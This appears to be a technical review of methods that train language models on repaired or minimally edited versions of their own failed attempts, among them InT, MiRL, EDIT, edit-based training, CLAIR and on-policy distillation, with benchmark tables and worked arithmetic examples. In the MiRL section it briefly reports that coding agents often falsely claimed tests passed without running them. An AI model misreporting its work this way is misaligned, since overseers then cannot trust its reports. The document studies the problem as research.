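The training problems came from three mathematics collections and from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems. From the three collections, the team kept only problems the model had failed to solve in 64 or 128 attempts. Of 4,048 problems, 1,076 had a repair with at least one successful continuation. The team trained the model on these repairs for four passes, which took only about 67 updates, and then ran 400 steps of ordinary GRPO.

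The next table compares InT with other ways of preparing the same model for reinforcement learning. Scores are pass@1 for the first two benchmarks and pass@8 for the other two, all in percent. The last column is the mean of the four.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 32.0 |
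| RL with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.9 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.2 |
| SFT on full self-rewrites, then RL | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.9 |

In the paper's results, InT averages 33.72 and reinforcement learning alone averages 28.26, a lead of 5.5 points. That average includes the reward on the training problems, where InT scored 28.83 and reinforcement learning alone scored 13.47. The comparison on training problems favors InT because the training set contains only problems for which a repair had already worked. On the four benchmarks alone, InT leads by 2.9 points.

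The paper's best-known result is a gain of almost 14 points over the untrained model on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for 11.8 of those points. The test used only 40 problems, selected because their answers were easy to check, so the remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem. Averaging over 128 attempts makes each problem's score more reliable but doesn't make the 40 problems more representative. The gain over reinforcement learning alone is larger on Apex Shortlist, at 5.5 points.

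Training on reference solutions made the model perform worse than before. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the text's low probability under the original model. The InT repairs were the most probable, followed in order by the self-rewrites, the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and the reference solutions. Learning very improbable text spreads the next-token distribution over more options, which makes later rollouts more random. Longer training would fit the text better but could distort the model's existing way of reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between probability and performance doesn't prove causation.

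InT beat full self-rewrites by 6.2 points on average. This comparison is especially informative because the same model wrote both kinds of text using the same reference solutions. But full rewrites include an ending, and training on an ending was harmful in the ablation, so some of InT's advantage may come from leaving out the ending rather than from keeping the original opening.

The paper has no PRM baseline, so whether InT outperforms a PRM-based method is untested. Yang and colleagues argue that no high-quality PRM exists for Qwen3 models, that training one is expensive, and that existing PRMs do poorly on difficult problems. However, a comparison was possible, because Liu and colleagues used a PRM built for Qwen2.5 to find first errors in Qwen3 rollouts, and the resulting training outperformed GRPO.

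### The debt to DAgger

Correcting a learner in the situations it reaches through its own actions is an older idea from imitation learning. A car trained only on recordings of a good driver has few examples of how to recover after drifting toward the edge of the road, so one small error leads to others. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, lets the learner act, then asks an expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. HG-DAgger adapted the method to self-driving, with human experts making the corrections.

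In InT, the model with the reference solution takes the place of the expert and corrects one point per attempt. DAgger repeats the process as the learner improves, while InT collects its repairs once. Repetition can matter because an improved policy makes different mistakes. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) tested this in *CausalOPD* by training either on repairs of the policy's latest attempts or only on repairs from the first round. Training on the latest repairs produced entirely valid reasoning in 83.2% of answers, compared with 74.2% for first-round repairs.

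### Boundaries set by domain rules

CausalOPD handles fault diagnosis in ventilation systems, medical diagnosis and insider-trading judgments. Each step of a solution names its evidence, the rule it applies and its conclusion, so a teacher model can check the step against written rules for the field. The teacher marks each step as verified, violated or unresolved. The first violated step becomes the boundary for the repair only if every earlier step is verified. The main method excludes attempts with an unresolved step before the boundary, so it doesn't treat missing evidence as proof of correctness.

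This approach located the first wrong step exactly in 96.9% to 98.5% of the cases that had one, judged against separately constructed reasoning chains. This is more direct evidence than InT provides, because Yang and colleagues measured whether repairs succeeded but not how often the model correctly identified the first wrong step. The accuracy depends on detailed rules and structured solutions, which open-ended mathematics usually lacks.

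CausalOPD also makes the opposite choice about what to train on, using the correct opening only as context and computing the loss on the repaired step and its continuation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the InT ablation. CausalOPD's teacher has verified every step of the continuation, whereas an InT continuation only had to reach the right answer. The student has also learned to write openings from an earlier round of SFT on complete solutions.

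After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the student further from the same boundary. The full method reached the 83.2% above, whereas reinforcement learning on whole attempts with the same reward terms reached 64.4%. Starting from a random step recovered 41% of the gain from starting at the first wrong step, so training on a shorter stretch of text may explain some of the benefit, but more than half depends on where training starts. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as valid only if an automatic scorer accepted every step. Human raters agreed with the scorer on about 91% to 92% of a sample.

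*MedEvo* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, also includes the continuation in the corrected text. It keeps the correct opening word for word and adds a hint phrased as a natural recovery. The same student then writes up to five continuations, stopping when one has the right answer and passes a further check.

### Agents that need repeated repairs

An agent that works through a command line can make several unrelated mistakes in one task. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds them through repeated repairs. A 27-billion-parameter model checks each step that a 4-billion-parameter agent proposes. If the step is likely to cause failure, the larger model writes a correction, and the task continues from there so that later mistakes can appear. If three corrections in a row fail the check, the method discards the attempt.

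Across 2,017 tasks, this produced 12,746 wrong steps. Eight recurring habits accounted for 52.1% of them. The most frequent was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they pass without running them.

Training restores the computer to its state just before a wrong step and lets the agent try again. The agent never imitates the teacher's corrections. A rollout earns a reward only if it completes the task and a judging model classifies the next five steps as avoiding the original mistake. To restore the state, the program reruns the earlier commands and checks that each produces the same output. Only 219 of 640 starting points passed this check.

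The agent must therefore find its own replacement, and it often can. When the untrained agent tried again at new points where it had made a false claim about tests, it repeated the mistake in only about 27% of samples. MiRL reduced that to 8%. On the InT problems, however, removing the wrong step hardly helped, so reinforcement learning from that point would have had almost no successes to reward.

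The next table shows the contribution of each part on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks. Every run used 189 training tasks.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on random tasks | 43.4% |
| On tasks where the recurring mistakes occurred | 37.4% |
| Starting just before those mistakes | 45.3% |
| With the added requirement to avoid the mistake | 51.8% |

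The selected tasks were harder, so starting near the mistakes mostly made up for their difficulty. MiRL also outperformed TMax-4B, which was trained from the same base on a pool of 14,600 tasks and scored 47.4%. However, Tian and colleagues chose among saved checkpoints by their scores on this same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL averaged 21.1% over 16 evaluation runs and TMax-4B averaged 20.2%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. MiRL used 35% as many rollouts as TMax-4B, so the evidence for greater efficiency is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

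### Choosing the step that changes the verdict

In some tasks, the most damaging step isn't the first questionable one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to grade exam answers and looked for the step that moved its expected mark furthest from the correct one. After each step, a program appends the start of a final verdict and reads the probability the model gives each possible mark. If $\hat m_k$ is the average mark under those probabilities and $m^*$ is the correct mark, the change at step $k$ is

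$$\Delta_k = |\hat m_{k-1} - m^*| - |\hat m_k - m^*|$$

Suppose the correct mark is 4 and the expected mark falls from 3.4 to 2.1 when the grader rejects a valid phrase. Then $\Delta_k$ is $0.6-1.9=-1.3$, and EDIT selects that step for revision. Among the most harmful steps, EDIT prioritizes those that depend little on the mark scheme, the student's answer and the earlier reasoning. The grader then rewrites the selected step, and EDIT keeps the revision if any of four continuations reaches the correct mark.

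Choosing the step this way was only slightly better than choosing at random from similar positions. On biology answers, 33.5% of revisions passed the filter with EDIT's choice and 30.0% with random choices. On history answers, the figures were 22.0% and 16.6%. Reaching the correct mark is weak evidence of a good repair because there are few possible marks. If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching it by luck, at least one of four continuations will reach it 34% of the time.

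The choice of step seemed to matter more after training. On history answers, agreement with the correct marks was 0.863 with EDIT's method of choosing steps and 0.820 without it. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more heavily.

Wu and colleagues also compared EDIT with InT. On 37 unseen questions, agreement after SFT was 0.831 for EDIT and 0.793 for InT. InT did especially badly on physics answers that deserved no marks. There were only 11 of these, and InT gave none of them a zero, while EDIT gave 7 a zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting a helpful redirection teaches the grader to look for reasons to give credit. However, EDIT's training data also included attempts that were right from the start, and InT's did not, so the choice of step may not explain the whole difference.

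### How repairs go wrong

A repair placed after the first error leaves that error in the steps before it. For example, if a model keeps 96−15=71 and repairs only the later multiplication, InT's loss makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong subtraction. The success filter does little to prevent this. If the policy recovers from the wrong subtraction once in eight tries, at least one of 32 continuations will succeed about 99% of the time. A repair placed too early does less harm, because it only discards some correct work.

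Even a correctly placed replacement can pass the filter because of a lucky continuation. In the InT test, 29 of the 334 problems were solved at least once with the original mistake still in place, so success after a replacement doesn't prove that the replacement caused it. A stricter filter would compare the success rates with and without the replacement, and keep it only if the rate clearly improved. That would need more continuations, and it still wouldn't detect a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

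The replacement can also leak the answer. InT discards replacements that state it, but a formula can still reveal it. In a sample output from Yang and colleagues, the task is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of length 2025 in a certain kind of sequence, and the answer is 2026. The replacement mentions a sequence with exactly $k+1$ distinct blocks of length $k$. It passed the model's self-check for leaks, although substituting 2025 for $k$ gives the answer. The policy might then learn to state a conclusion it can't derive, a problem that also arises with teachers who can see the solution.

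In other cases, the attempt's plan was wrong from the start. A solver can choose an approach that never leads to the answer and still write only true statements. Such an attempt contains no error by InT's definition, and the model's instructions are to propose nothing. If a calculation does go wrong, correcting it only lets the policy continue with the same unsuitable plan.

Most failures produce no usable repair. InT found none for 73% of its hard problems, and EDIT found none for 63% of the wrong biology attempts and 76% of the wrong history attempts. The training data therefore favors attempts that a local change can fix. Hints may help with some of the others. On 176 problems that the model hadn't solved in 16 attempts with a hint, it solved 11 when it continued from a correct opening with a hint, 18 when it continued from a replacement step, and 25 when it had both the hint and the replacement.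 Yang and colleagues suggest that the hint sets the initial direction, while the replacement corrects a later mistake.

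## How repair for training differs from minimal-change editing

Repair for training aims to improve the model, while copy-editing aims to improve the text, so a correction that serves one aim can fail at the other. The two can look alike because a repair keeps the good part of a failed attempt and changes the rest, as a careful copy-editor would.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Minimal-change editing comes from grammatical error correction, the task of correcting mistakes in written sentences, often those of language learners. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines minimal editing as correcting only the parts that are clearly wrong, without further improving fluency. Fluency editing also allows rewording to make the sentence sound natural to a native speaker. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) gives both kinds of correction for one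 learner's sentence, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal edit fixes the spelling and grammar but keeps the learner's wording, so people are "dragged to buy it" and the sentence still sounds awkward. The fluency edit also moves words around to get "such a good impression" and replaces "dragged" with "compelled".

The preference for small edits in grammatical error correction grew out of teaching. Early systems gave learners feedback on particular kinds of mistakes, so annotators had to mark and code each error. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* that this coding pushes annotators toward small changes that are easy to label. In 2014, the field's main competition asked systems to correct every error in a sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues considered that a proofreader's job and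 proposed fluency as the goal.

To support this, they collected eight corrections for each of about 1,300 sentences. Experts and non-experts each wrote two minimal edits and two fluency edits. The minimal edits made about two changes per sentence, and the experts' fluency edits made about four. Two experts produced identical corrections for 39% of sentences when asked for minimal edits and 15% when asked for fluency edits. Judges then ranked the versions of 300 sentences and placed both sets of fluency edits above all the minimal ones.

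The judges compared the sentences only as texts, so their ranking doesn't show which kind of correction teaches a learner more. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, consider minimal edits essential in education because they help learners revise their own errors while preserving their intended meaning. Teaching is closer to training a language model, since the correction is meant to change the writer as well as the text.

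Minimal-edit tests penalize a wrong change more than a missed error. *Precision* $P$ is the share of a system's changes that are right, and *recall* $R$ is the share of the errors that it corrects. The usual score gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Prompted language models tend to overcorrect, replacing correct phrases with synonyms or polishing the style. When Karpo and Chernodub told Qwen3-8B to make only minimal edits, its precision rose from 45% to 56% and its recall fell from 47% to 28%. Its $F_{0.5}$, which favors precision, rose slightly from 45.6 to 46.7, but a score that weights precision and recall equally would have fallen from 46 to 37.

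Repair for training requires less caution than minimal-change editing. A team can test a replacement step by letting the policy continue from it, and can discard many of the bad replacements before training. Keeping the original wording matters only where it helps the policy learn.

### Four corrections of attempt A

Suppose attempt A ends by stating its answer, so that it reads 12×8=96, 96−15=71, 71×3=213, answer 213. There are at least four ways to correct it:

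- A one-number edit changes the first 71 to 81 and leaves everything else. The next line is still 71×3=213, and the answer is still wrong.
- A consistent edit changes four numbers, turning both 71s into 81 and both 213s into 243.
- A repair keeps 12×8=96, replaces the second step with 96−15=81, discards the rest and lets the policy continue.
- A full rewrite replaces the whole attempt with a new solution.

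| | One-number edit | Consistent edit | Repair | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the corrected step | False for this problem | True | True if the policy continues correctly | True if the writer is right |
| Size of the change | One number | Four numbers | One step, plus a new ending of any length | Everything |
| Likelihood under the policy | Very low at the second 71, which contradicts the line before | High except at the first 81 | High except at the replacement | Usually the lowest |
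| Author | Policy, except one number | Policy, except four numbers | Policy, except one step | Another writer, or the policy with a reference solution |
| Test of success | The fault is gone and the rest is unchanged | The same, and the text is consistent | The policy reaches the right answer, and later solves more problems by itself | The new solution is correct |

The one-number edit is the worst of the four as a text, but its value as a training example depends on which tokens the loss covers. SFT raises a target token's score in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. If the policy gives 81 a probability of 0.30 after "96−15=", this factor is 0.70. On the next line, where 71 contradicts the corrected subtraction, the policy might give 71 a probability of 0.001, which makes the factor 0.999. Training on the whole text would therefore raise the score of the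 contradictory 71 the most.

If the loss covers only the first 81, however, the one-number edit, the consistent edit and the repair all produce the same update, which makes 81 more likely after "96−15=". The text after that 81 doesn't affect the training, so a solution with a wrong answer can be as good a training example as a correct one.

The ending still matters for finding and checking corrections. When the policy continues from 96−15=81, the result shows whether the replacement helps and exposes any later mistake. A consistent edit does not test this, because the editor, rather than the policy, writes the later numbers.

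Consistent edits also become harder as solutions get longer. If the line after the subtraction had been "71 is prime, so the pens can't be packed in equal bundles", it would need a different argument, since 81 is 9×9, and so would everything that relies on it. The editor would have to solve the rest of the problem while staying as close as possible to a text that no longer makes sense. A repair leaves that work to the policy, which can take another route.

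### When the two coincide and when no small edit exists

Editing and repair give the same result when nothing later depends on the fault. If a solution correctly reaches 81×3=243 and then states the answer as 234, correcting that number leaves no later steps to discard. Misspellings and missing units are similar, as are most errors in a learner's sentence, because correcting the spelling of one word rarely changes what the next sentence should say.

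A missing step is an intermediate case. One failed attempt at the pen problem went straight from 12×8=96 to 96×3=288. An editor can insert 96−15=81 and change the next step to 81×3=243, but must first notice that the shop gave away 15 pens.

A mathematical solution with an unsuitable plan may contain no false line to edit or repair, and the smallest change that makes it correct is then close to a full rewrite. Grammatical correction has similar cases. One sentence in the collection that Napoles and colleagues published contains the words "as many conch wanna term work". A human annotator worked out that the writer meant "many coaches wanted teamwork", but none of the four systems they tested did.

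### What attempt B needs

Attempt B reads 12×8=86, 86−15=81, 81×3=243. Its answer is already right, and changing both 86s to 96 makes every line true. Changing only the first 86 would leave 86−15=81, which is false. The smallest consistent edit therefore changes two numbers, compared with four for attempt A.

Attempt B is easy to correct, but a method such as InT never tries, because it repairs only attempts with wrong answers. Its success filter would not help either. Most continuations of the original false steps already reach 243, so reaching 243 after a replacement doesn't show that the replacement is correct. A PRM, a judging model, a person or, here, a calculator has to check the steps themselves. Once the check has found the error 12×8=86, either an edit or a repair works, as long as the loss doesn't cover the false 86−15.

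### Training on edits of one or two tokens

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines a minimal edit with a repair. Its method, edit-based training, teaches a model to follow instructions about how to reason. The six instructions in the training set require the model to reason in capital letters, in JSON (a data format), in a given language, within a word limit, without commas or with a disclaimer.

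The policy first writes a response. An editor finds the earliest place where the reasoning violates the instruction and proposes the smallest replacement. The policy then continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks again. This repeats until the response complies. If it still doesn't comply after ten edits, the method discards the example. Simple scripts do the editing for instructions about commas, capital letters and word limits. GPT-5 handles the language and disclaimer instructions and repairs malformed JSON.

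In one example, the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The policy starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the opening with a little Chinese. The editor continues making edits until the policy keeps to Chinese by itself. The policy then gives the final answer in Chinese too, so a last edit switches the answer to English.

The training target is usually even shorter than the editor's replacement, averaging fewer than two tokens. It starts at the first token that differs from the original response and grows only until the policy's next token would also differ from the original. Suppose the method corrected attempt A, and every number and line break were one token. The target would start with 81. The policy's next token would be a line break, as in the original, so the target would grow to include it. The policy would then write 81 where the original had 71,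 so the target would end after the line break. Training ignores the editor's later changes, which also limits the harm from overcorrection.

The loss has two parts. If $E$ is the set of edited tokens and $C$ the set of tokens that the policy wrote after an edit, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} \mathrm{KL}_t$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the trained policy's next-token distribution and the original model's. The first part teaches the correction, and the second keeps the policy's other writing close to what it was.

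The *offline* version of the method collects edits once, from the original model. The *online* version keeps collecting them from the current policy, as DAgger does, so the edits follow the policy's mistakes as they change.

### What edit-based training changed

Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B and compared two versions of their method with three others: SFT on the same edited traces, with the loss on both the edits and the policy's own continuations; SFT on complete GPT-5 responses; and GRPO with a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

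| Test | Base | SFT, edited traces | SFT, GPT-5 traces | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, trained instructions | 13 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| The same instructions, new kind of prompt | 21 | 57 | 97 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| Compliance, unseen instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| IMO-AnswerBench, no instruction | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

The most informative comparison is between offline edits and SFT, because both use the same traces. Part of the difference is probably due to how much weight the edits get in the loss. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and ten of them are edits, ordinary SFT gives the edits 0.5% of the weight, while edit-based training gives them half. The results for word limits fit this explanation. In that case the correction is a single intervention at the boundary between reasoning and answer, and compliance was 7%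 after SFT and 99.9% after offline edits.

GRPO remained at 0% on JSON formatting. The base model never complied with that instruction, so every rollout in a group probably failed and the advantages were zero. An edit can still be made when every rollout fails. With a second base model, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, GRPO reached 13% overall, compared with 79% for offline edits and 96% for online edits.

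SFT on GPT-5's responses made the model follow the trained instructions more often than offline edits did, but it also cut the model's score on IMO-AnswerBench by almost a third. The online version's drop from 61% to 59% is within the variation between runs.

Online training improved compliance with the trained instructions more than offline training did, but it did much worse on three unseen ones, such as comparing two approaches before choosing. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that online training concentrates on the few violations that remain in its six categories, while offline training keeps the full range of the original model's failures. Drift from the original model is another possible cause. When they removed the KL term from offline training, compliance with the trained instructions fell only from 87% to 85%, but compliance with the unseen ones fell from 68% to 30%, close to the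 online figure.

All of these gains are in compliance. None of the six instructions requires a correct argument, and the editor in these experiments did not repair mathematical errors. The paper leaves the correction of substantive reasoning errors to future work. These results don't show that such correction would succeed, because a small edit is enough to make a model reason in Chinese if it already can. One number is also enough to fix attempt A, but on a hard problem two tokens will rarely contain the missing idea. Replacement steps in InT are much longer than that.

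In a further experiment that came closer to correcting content, Yakovleva and colleagues taught the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement such as avoiding a forbidden word, and revise it if the review found a violation. The editor also corrected reviews that missed a violation. When the prompt asked for this procedure, accuracy on single requirements rose from 85% to 96% for the kinds used in training but fell slightly for other kinds. As in attempt B, the model was worse at finding faults than at correcting them. It noticed only 18% of its 631 faulty first drafts, and 62% of the revisions that followed succeeded, so it fixed about 11% of the faulty drafts.

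### Minimally revised preference pairs

A revised text can also serve as the preferred text in a preference pair. Yakovleva and colleagues give a DPO version of their loss but don't test it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on whole answers to general questions. In its method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the model to be trained writes an answer and a stronger model revises it as little as possible. The revision is then preferred over the original.

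The argument for small revisions is that they make credit assignment easier. Two independent answers differ in wording, length, order and correctness, and training on the pair can reinforce any of these differences. If a revision changes only what was wrong, the original and the revision differ only in the corrections.

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser or judge, and built four sets of answer pairs from the same prompts. The table shows how similar the two answers in a pair were and the largest gain on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each gain is the best result over five training objectives and 18 checkpoints.

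| Source of the preferred answer | Shared tokens | Character edits between the answers | Gain, June 2024 version | Gain, August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the model's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two answers by the model | 39% | 1,258 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Better of two answers by other models | 18% | 1,203 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

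The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both. With the training objective that worked best for CLAIR, revisions raised the score on the June version by 7.65 points, while new answers lowered it by 1.70. But on the August version, CLAIR leads the second row by only 0.6 points, and on another benchmark, which uses a language model as judge, the second row scored higher.

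The revisions were also far from minimal. The difference in characters between a revision and the original answer was only 12% smaller than the difference between two separate answers by the same model. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city being a culinary capital. The prompt asked for more clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so these are fluency edits by the standards of grammatical correction. The experiment supports revision over independent answers, but provides little evidence about whether a revision should be as small as possible.

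The results depended heavily on the objective. DPO's best checkpoint gained only 0.55 points from the CLAIR pairs on the June version. As with step pairs, DPO controls only the difference between the two texts, so it can make both less likely. The objective that worked, APO-zero, treats them separately. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected texts relative to the original model, multiplied by a constant, its loss is

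$$L = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

A policy with $r^+=0.5$ and $r^-=-0.5$ has the same DPO loss, 0.31, as one with $r^+=-0.5$ and $r^-=-1.5$, although the second has become less likely to write the preferred text. Under APO-zero, the first has the lower loss, −0.245 compared with −0.195. APO-zero suits CLAIR because the revisions are usually better than what the model writes. When the preferred texts are worse than the model's own answers, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend a variant that lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected text.

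### How close the training text should be to the model's own

A common argument for small corrections is that training works best on text the model might have written itself. Yang and colleagues found a correlation between a text's probability under the original model and the results of training on it, which fits this argument. But their measure favors repairs almost automatically, because it averages over all tokens and most of a repaired text is the model's own. Suppose the model wrote a correct opening of 3,000 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.3, and a replacement step adds 150 tokens with an average of 1.5. The average for the whole text is 0.36, close to that of the opening, although the model would hardly ever have written the replacement.

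The other two studies help distinguish several meanings of closeness. After SFT on GPT-5's traces, Qwen's score on IMO-AnswerBench fell from 61% to 43%, even with a KL penalty on unrelated text. Imitating another model's complete reasoning can therefore damage skills that the training didn't target. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between the two models' styles of reasoning. SFT on Qwen's own edited traces caused no such damage.

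But probability under the model doesn't explain the CLAIR results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the revised answers and GPT-4 Turbo's new answers both started with a low likelihood, which changed in similar ways during training. Yet they had opposite effects on the benchmark. Unlike the new answers, the revisions stayed close to the particular answers they corrected.

Training text also can't be too probable. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets an SFT push of only 0.01, so the policy learns almost nothing from text it already writes reliably. A useful correction needs at least one improbable token, and the case for staying close to the policy's own writing is strongest for the rest of the text. Edit-based training follows this idea most directly, using text that the policy wrote except for an unlikely token or two. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes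 a step further with a teacher that writes no edits and only scores the student's own text, which leaves about 2% of the tokens in wrong rollouts to train on.

### Why InT trains on the opening and edit-based training does not

InT solved 40 more of 235 problems when the loss covered the correct opening as well as the replacement. Edit-based training puts no loss on the opening and still works well. These results don't directly conflict, because neither study tested the other's arrangement. The SFT baseline of Yakovleva and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of training on the opening, because it adds the text both before and after each edit to the loss. Both studies got better results without training the model to imitate the text after the edit.

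The most likely reason for the difference is how often the correction applies. Suppose a policy has five equally likely approaches to a hard problem, and a repair corrects a mistake that occurs in only one. If training covers only the replacement step, the correction helps in only a fifth of attempts. Training on the opening as well makes that approach more common, so the policy more often reaches the place where the correction helps. Yang and colleagues gave essentially this explanation, so their result may partly reflect the model learning a route through particular problems.

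An instruction to reason in Chinese or in capital letters is different because every approach violates it in the same way, usually within the first few words. There is therefore hardly any opening to imitate, and the correction applies from almost any starting point.

The loss on the opening may also help keep the policy close to its original behavior while it learns an unfamiliar step, because most of an InT training text is the policy's own writing. In edit-based training, the KL term does this for the text after each edit. Yakovleva and colleagues note that SFT on a model's own continuations has a related effect. Performance on unseen instructions falls sharply without the KL term, which suggests that some way of limiting drift is necessary, at least for general use.

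Training InT with a KL term in place of the loss on the opening could test both explanations. If the anchor explains the result, the policy should still solve most of the 40 problems. If the policy needs to learn the route to the correction, it should fail on most of them, and the difference should be larger on the training problems than on new ones.

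## Distilling from a teacher that scores the student's mistakes

In on-policy distillation, one language model (the student) writes a complete attempt at a problem, and another (the teacher) computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A failed attempt gets a separate signal for every token, and nobody has to write a correction. The drawback is that the teacher has to score text that already contains the student's mistakes.

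### The log ratio at each token

The usual objective is the KL divergence of the student $\pi_\theta$ from the teacher $\pi_T$, summed over the positions in the student's own rollouts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Researchers call this *reverse KL* because it averages over the student's distribution. *Forward KL* averages over the teacher's. Many programs estimate reverse KL from the sampled token alone, using the log ratio

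$$k_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and give that token the coefficient $-k_t$. A token that the student finds more probable than the teacher does becomes less likely.

Suppose the student is completing "96−15=" in attempt A with the same probabilities as before, and the teacher strongly favors 81.

| Next number | Student | Teacher | Log ratio | Average change in score |
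|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.50 | 0.06 | +2.12 | −0.53 |
| 81 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.10 | +0.65 |
| 91 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +1.61 | −0.08 |
| 111 | 0.05 | 0.01 | +1.61 | −0.03 |

The reverse KL at this position is 1.05, which is the average log ratio weighted by the student's probabilities. The last column shows the average update over many samples. This update raises only the score of 81, unlike a plain penalty on 71.

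The update is still proportional to the student's own probability for each token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, compare the two directions of KL for a choice between two tokens. If the student takes one of them with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, the log-odds of that token change at rates proportional to

$$\text{reverse: } 2p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) \qquad \text{forward: } 2(q-p)$$

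If the student almost never writes 81 ($p=0.001$) and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, the rate is 0.018 under reverse KL and 1.80 under forward KL. Reverse KL therefore starts about a hundred times more slowly, although both objectives have the same target.

Li and colleagues tested this with teachers they had trained to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake the students almost never made. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. When they scaled reverse KL's gradient to match the size of forward KL's at the decision whether to end the list, the students picked up the error. Without this scaling, reverse KL still passed on the error within 210 steps in three of eight runs with one of the models.

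The same delay should affect corrections that the student rarely writes, as is usually the case on hard problems. However, the experiment covered planted errors at single decisions, and in a longer mathematics run students did adopt teacher phrases they had never used before.

### What the teacher predicts after a wrong step

The teacher's score for the wrong 71 in attempt A is useful because the text before it is still correct. From the next line on, the teacher is predicting how a faulty solution continues. After "71×3=", the student might give 213 a probability of 0.97 and the teacher 0.99. The log ratio is −0.02, so training makes 213 slightly more likely, and the score at this position doesn't show that the number of pens is wrong.

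A good teacher might instead predict the word "wait" after the faulty subtraction, which could teach the student to recheck its work. *SCOPE* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a teacher can recover from a student's mistakes. A 1.5-billion-parameter student attempted 2,000 mathematics problems. The researchers cut the wrong attempts off at various lengths and had a 7-billion-parameter teacher finish them. They grouped the attempts by the teacher's *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half.

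The teacher recovered less often when more of the wrong attempt was kept. With 80% kept, it reached the right answer only about 35% of the time even in the best group, which had the lowest perplexity. That group did better than the highest-perplexity group at every length, by up to 19.4 points. Part of the gap could reflect difficulty, since easier problems may also produce attempts with lower perplexity. The attempts were also cut without regard to where the first error was, so some of the shorter openings may still have been correct.

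SCOPE, the training method in the same paper, gives less weight to wrong attempts to which the teacher assigns a low probability. Within a group of attempts at one problem, the weight is inversely proportional to the teacher's perplexity, so an attempt with a perplexity of 1.5 counts twice as much as one with 3. For correct attempts, SCOPE uses no teacher signal and directly raises their probability, with extra weight on those to which the student assigned a low probability.

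On six mathematics benchmarks, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average accuracy from 47.9% to 52.3%, and SCOPE raised it to 55.2%. Reversing the teacher weights lowered the AIME 2024 score from 42.7% to 38.6%. This drop supports the weighting more directly than the recovery experiment does, because the weights compare attempts at the same problem.

### Training only on problems the student fails

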